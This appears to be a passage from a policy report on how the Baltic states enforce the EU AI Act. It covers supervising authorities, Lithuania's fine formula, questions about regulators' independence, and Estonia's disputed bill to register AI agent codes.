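| **Basis for the division** | Planned implementing law | Information report considered by cabinet on 25 February 2025 | Law of 5 November 2026 |
| **In force in December 2026** | Not confirmed | Contact point, yes; other powers unclear | Yes, since 1 December |

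Only Lithuania has clearly assigned a specific body to run AI regulatory sandboxes. In Latvia, the Artificial Intelligence Centre is an obvious candidate. In Estonia, sandboxes come under the economy ministry.

### Software that ranks job applicants

The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. A firm that sells such software will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data and make human oversight possible, but only from 2 December 2027. Until then, no authority in Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania can fine the firm for failing to do so.

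Some rules already apply. Since February 2025 the Act has banned employers from using AI to read workers' emotions, and since August 2026 it has required chatbots that interview candidates to make clear that they are chatbots. The notifying authority is unlikely to matter to this firm, because the Act lets providers of recruitment software assess their own compliance without an outside certifier.

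In Lithuania the firm would deal mainly with the State Labour Inspectorate, and with RRT on transparency. Before launch, it could ask the Innovation Agency for advice or a place in the sandbox. A rejected applicant, an employee, a customer or a competitor can complain to the supervising authority, which must then ask the company for an explanation and give it at least ten working days to reply. Valūnas, a lawyer on the board of the company Silensis, explained in *Tinkamai neprižiūrimas dirbtinis intelektas įmonei gali kainuoti nuo kelių tūkstančių iki milijonų* (November 2026) that failing to provide the information is itself a breach.

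The Act sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Lithuania's law adds a formula. The authority starts from 5%, 15% or 60% of the maximum, depending on how serious the breach is, and adjusts the amount to the company's income. It can then cut the fine by up to half if the company cooperates, or raise it by up to half if the company hid or repeated the breach. Valūnas worked out the fine, before that last step, for a transparency breach of medium seriousness:

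| Company's annual income | Base fine |
|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | €6,750 |
| €8 million | about €26,000 |
| €200 million | about €731,000 |

If a company has stopped a minor breach and put it right, the authority issues a warning instead of a fine. It may still publish its decision, which could worry a small software firm more than a fine would.

In Latvia the same firm would deal with the Data State Inspectorate, which is assigned to high-risk systems. The inspectorate would also impose any fine, once it has the power to do so. The Consumer Rights Protection Centre could direct an applicant to the right office. Someone who suspects discrimination could also go to the Ombudsman, who can obtain documents about the system but relies on the inspectorate to penalise the firm.

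Under Estonia's plan, the firm would probably answer to TTJA, the Data Protection Inspectorate or both. For now, an applicant's safest option is to complain to the inspectorate under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already restricts decisions about people made entirely by software. Applicants in Latvia and Lithuania can use the same regulation.

So one product could face a labour inspectorate in one country, a data protection authority in the next and a technical regulator in the third, and they may well concentrate on different faults. Under the Act, when one country's authority acts against a system, the Commission or another country's authority can object, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified.

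### Whether existing regulators suit the work

Using existing bodies was quick, at least for naming a point of contact, and it is cheap. These bodies also already know how to inspect a company and order it to correct a fault. CMS makes the stronger argument that AI is becoming part of every sector. Nobody can supervise a bank properly without supervising the AI it uses, so the central bank may as well do both. The same reasoning supports Latvia's choice of its aviation and railway authorities.

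Expertise is harder to find. The Act requires authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cyber security, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. Kurk Lietuvai's *DI akto įgyvendinimui reikalingų kompetencijų analizė ir rekomendacijos santrauka ir pristatymas* (2025) describes a survey of this expertise at RRT, the Innovation Agency, the fundamental rights bodies and four of the ten other planned surveillance authorities. The full study, Kurk Lietuvai's *DI akto įgyvendinimui reikalingų kompetencijų analizė ir rekomendacijos* (2025), recommends a national AI competence centre inside the coordinating body, a training programme and formal cooperation with business and universities. A shared centre makes sense for a country of Lithuania's size, because 11 authorities can hardly each hire a full set of specialists.

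According to Valūnas, most of the Lithuanian authorities plan just one post for the new work, and EIMIN acknowledges that real market surveillance is unlikely in the first year. Enforcement will therefore depend on complaints at first. This is a poor way to catch faulty recruitment software, because rejected applicants cannot see how the program ranked everyone else. It is too early to judge the authorities by results, since Lithuania's law is only days old and no fine under the Act is known in any of the three countries.

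The Commission says that market surveillance authorities should be independent, impartial and unbiased. In Lithuania, EIMIN promotes AI, coordinates the Act and helped write the law. But the Labour Inspectorate and RRT, which are not part of the ministry, have the power to fine a recruitment firm. This separation is probably the best feature of the Lithuanian model.

The Innovation Agency is the weak point in Lithuania's enforcement of the Act. It promotes innovation, advises companies and runs the sandbox where they test AI systems, but it also approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. *Inovacijų agentūros vadovų paskyrimai kelia klausimų* (Lrytas, October 2026) reported that six of the agency's nine new managers used to work under Paulius Petrauskas, a deputy economy minister. An employee dismissed by the agency questioned why it had appointed managers without competitions.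 The ministry said that Petrauskas had no influence on the decisions. Parliament's anti-corruption commission has set up a working group to examine the agency's reorganisation, according to Balčiūnaitė's *Seimo komisija nededa taško dėl Inovacijų agentūros pertvarkos, gilinsis toliau*.

Estonia could face a similar problem. The Data Protection Inspectorate comes under the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, which also promotes AI. EU law protects the inspectorate's independence when it enforces data protection rules. An Estonian implementing law would need to protect its work under the AI Act just as clearly, particularly when that work involves the government's own kratts.

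## What ministers and officials have said about AI risk

Baltic officials have worried about several dangers from AI, and one of the most common is adopting it too slowly. Estonia's taskforce took that view in 2019, and President Rinkēvičs's complaint about Latvia's Artificial Intelligence Centre in 2025 reflected a similar worry. Estonia's justice ministry was more concerned about people's rights in 2020.

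On 15 October 2026, Lithuania's Seimas backed the bill to implement the AI Act at its second stage. In a press release carried by ELTA, the Seimas said the bill aimed to create a safer and clearer environment for using AI. It also said the law would help companies and public bodies prepare for the Act's requirements.

By 2026 the Estonian government was most specific about security risks, particularly those that arise when people give an AI agent access to their accounts. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by itself on a person's behalf. This concern led to a bill, so it is the easiest of the stated risks to compare with later government action.

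### Data rules, skills and propaganda

On 12 February 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved its position on the EU's digital omnibus, the package that later postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Estonian Government (2026) told parliament that it supported simpler EU data law, to spare companies and public bodies unnecessary work and let them share data securely. It also wanted to ensure that changes to data protection rules did not make it harder to adopt or train AI. The government's emphasis had moved towards the burden of regulation since 2020, when the justice ministry proposed extra duties for anyone planning a high-risk system.

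The Institute of the Estonian Language publicly ranks large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on how well they write Estonian, know Estonian culture and resist propaganda. In June 2026 it presented the ranking to Eesti.ai, an advisory board set up by Prime Minister Kristen Michal. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the institute found that quality varied and that simpler, cheaper models often did worse in Estonian. It warned that people who use an unsuitable model could end up spreading misleading information.

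The institute wanted Estonia to help develop AI in Estonian, mainly by supplying good training data. That gives the government a reason unrelated to companies' costs to resist stricter data rules, though supplying the data could conflict with protecting privacy if it included personal information.

The AI skills project has made the most progress of the projects the board approved in April. Between April and June, about 1,200 people attended 35 workshops in six cities, and the organisers were aiming for 10,000 participants by the end of the year.

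### Michal's plan for AI agents

At the same June meeting, the board proposed that Estonia give AI agents digital identities, and Michal agreed. He announced the decision on X on 16 June 2026.

An AI agent that books a ticket or files a form today usually logs in as its user and can see and do everything the user can. Stan (2026) explained in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* that Estonia's digital identity system offers no alternative because the state designed it for humans. An agent cannot legally prove who it is, sign a document or take responsibility. Michal wrote that nobody should have to give an AI assistant access to all their rights, services and data.

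Michal wanted people to be able to limit what an AI agent could do. One agent might only view data, while another could prepare documents or payments, or spend up to a fixed sum. The state would also be able to check afterwards what the agent had done. In remarks reported in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), he said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible.

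Michal also asked how Estonia could use the technology "without losing control and accountability". He was talking about a user who has handed over too many permissions. In debates about advanced AI, "loss of control" often means instead that people can no longer correct or stop a system. Michal's plan might limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves, but he did not propose it as a safeguard against highly capable AI.

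Gizmodo, a technology news site, pointed out that Michal did not say in his post when the scheme would start or how the government would enforce it. It was also unclear which agents the scheme would cover.

### How registration would work

Liina Vahtras took over Estonia's plan to register AI agents when she became economy minister in September. Her ministry drafted a bill that would let a person register an "agent code". The draft was narrower than the original plan, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

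| | Original plan | Draft in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who could register an agent** | Individuals and companies | Individuals only, at first |
| **Agents per person** | Several | One |
| **What the agent would get** | A digital identity with limited powers | A code linked to its user, with no identity of its own |

The government would see how this version worked before deciding whether to go further.

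Suppose a woman in Tartu wants an AI agent to find her a cheap flight, one of the uses Vahtras described. She first registers an agent code, in addition to her personal code. The state links the new code to her and keeps it in a shared register. When the agent buys the ticket and picks a seat, the code shows that software made the purchase. If an authority later needs to know who was responsible, it can use the register to identify her.

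This would work only if the airline's website recognised the code, and a foreign airline has little reason to add a feature for one small country. Estonian public services are a more realistic place to start. But many of the tasks Michal mentioned in June, such as compiling reports and preparing declarations, are routine work for companies, which are outside the scheme for now.

Registration also appears to be voluntary, since the draft would let people register an agent but not require them to. The code would help honest users show which actions were their agent's. But a fraudster would not register, and an unregistered agent using someone's login would look exactly like that person.

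Vahtras argued that agents needed state regulation because users may give them credit card details. A code in a register would not by itself protect those details.

### Cybernetica's objections

The ministry allowed 12 days for consultation. By 19 October, practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised the bill, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in Estonia's Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости.

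Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent the most detailed criticism, in 11 pages of comments. According to Daily Baltic's summary of a report by the public broadcaster ERR, the company found the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, and thought it could be dangerous if adopted unchanged. Cybernetica advised ministries not to approve it.

Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, said that registering an agent would not make it secure. Knowing someone's personal code does not let anyone log in as them. Estonians prove their identity and sign documents with an ID card or the phone-based services Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Ansper wanted agents to have an equally strong way to do both.

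He warned that without this, the scheme could lower security overall. If users gave broad powers to an agent with weaker protection than an ID card, an attacker could break into the agent instead of the card.

Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This is consistent with the taskforce's 2019 advice that the law should keep addressing people and organisations, and suggests that Estonia was not about to make software a legal person. The reply does not address Ansper's objection about how an agent proves that it is the one its user registered.

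It is also a retreat from the government's promise in June of "digital identities for AI agents" with limited powers. Those limits were the best part of the plan, because they would have reduced what a stolen or faulty agent could do. A label on the agent's actions mainly helps people work out afterwards what happened.

Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) is preparing the missing rules and technical foundations that would let public services deal safely with agents acting for people and businesses. Its project, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, covers how to verify an agent's authority, who is responsible for what, and how to trace an agent's actions. It would make sense to settle these questions before issuing codes, or at least at the same time.

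### The bill goes to cabinet

No ministry, including Pakosta's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, had approved the draft by the deadline. The prime minister's Government Office was the only government body that approved it. A ministry's silence does not necessarily mean it opposed the bill, particularly after such a short consultation, but the bill reached the cabinet with little visible support outside the economy ministry and the prime minister's own staff.

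The cabinet approved the plan anyway on 12 November 2026, less than five months after Michal's announcement. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reported that Vahtras presented the plan as an amendment to the Public Information Act. Supporters called it a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

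According to the newspaper, the bill was meant to make it possible to tell whether a person or their agent carried out an action, and to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and traceable to a particular person. A register could distinguish people's actions from their agents' and make agents' actions traceable if people use it. Safety and control depend on the authentication and limits that critics and Michal himself had asked for.

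There was no news of a vote in parliament by early December.
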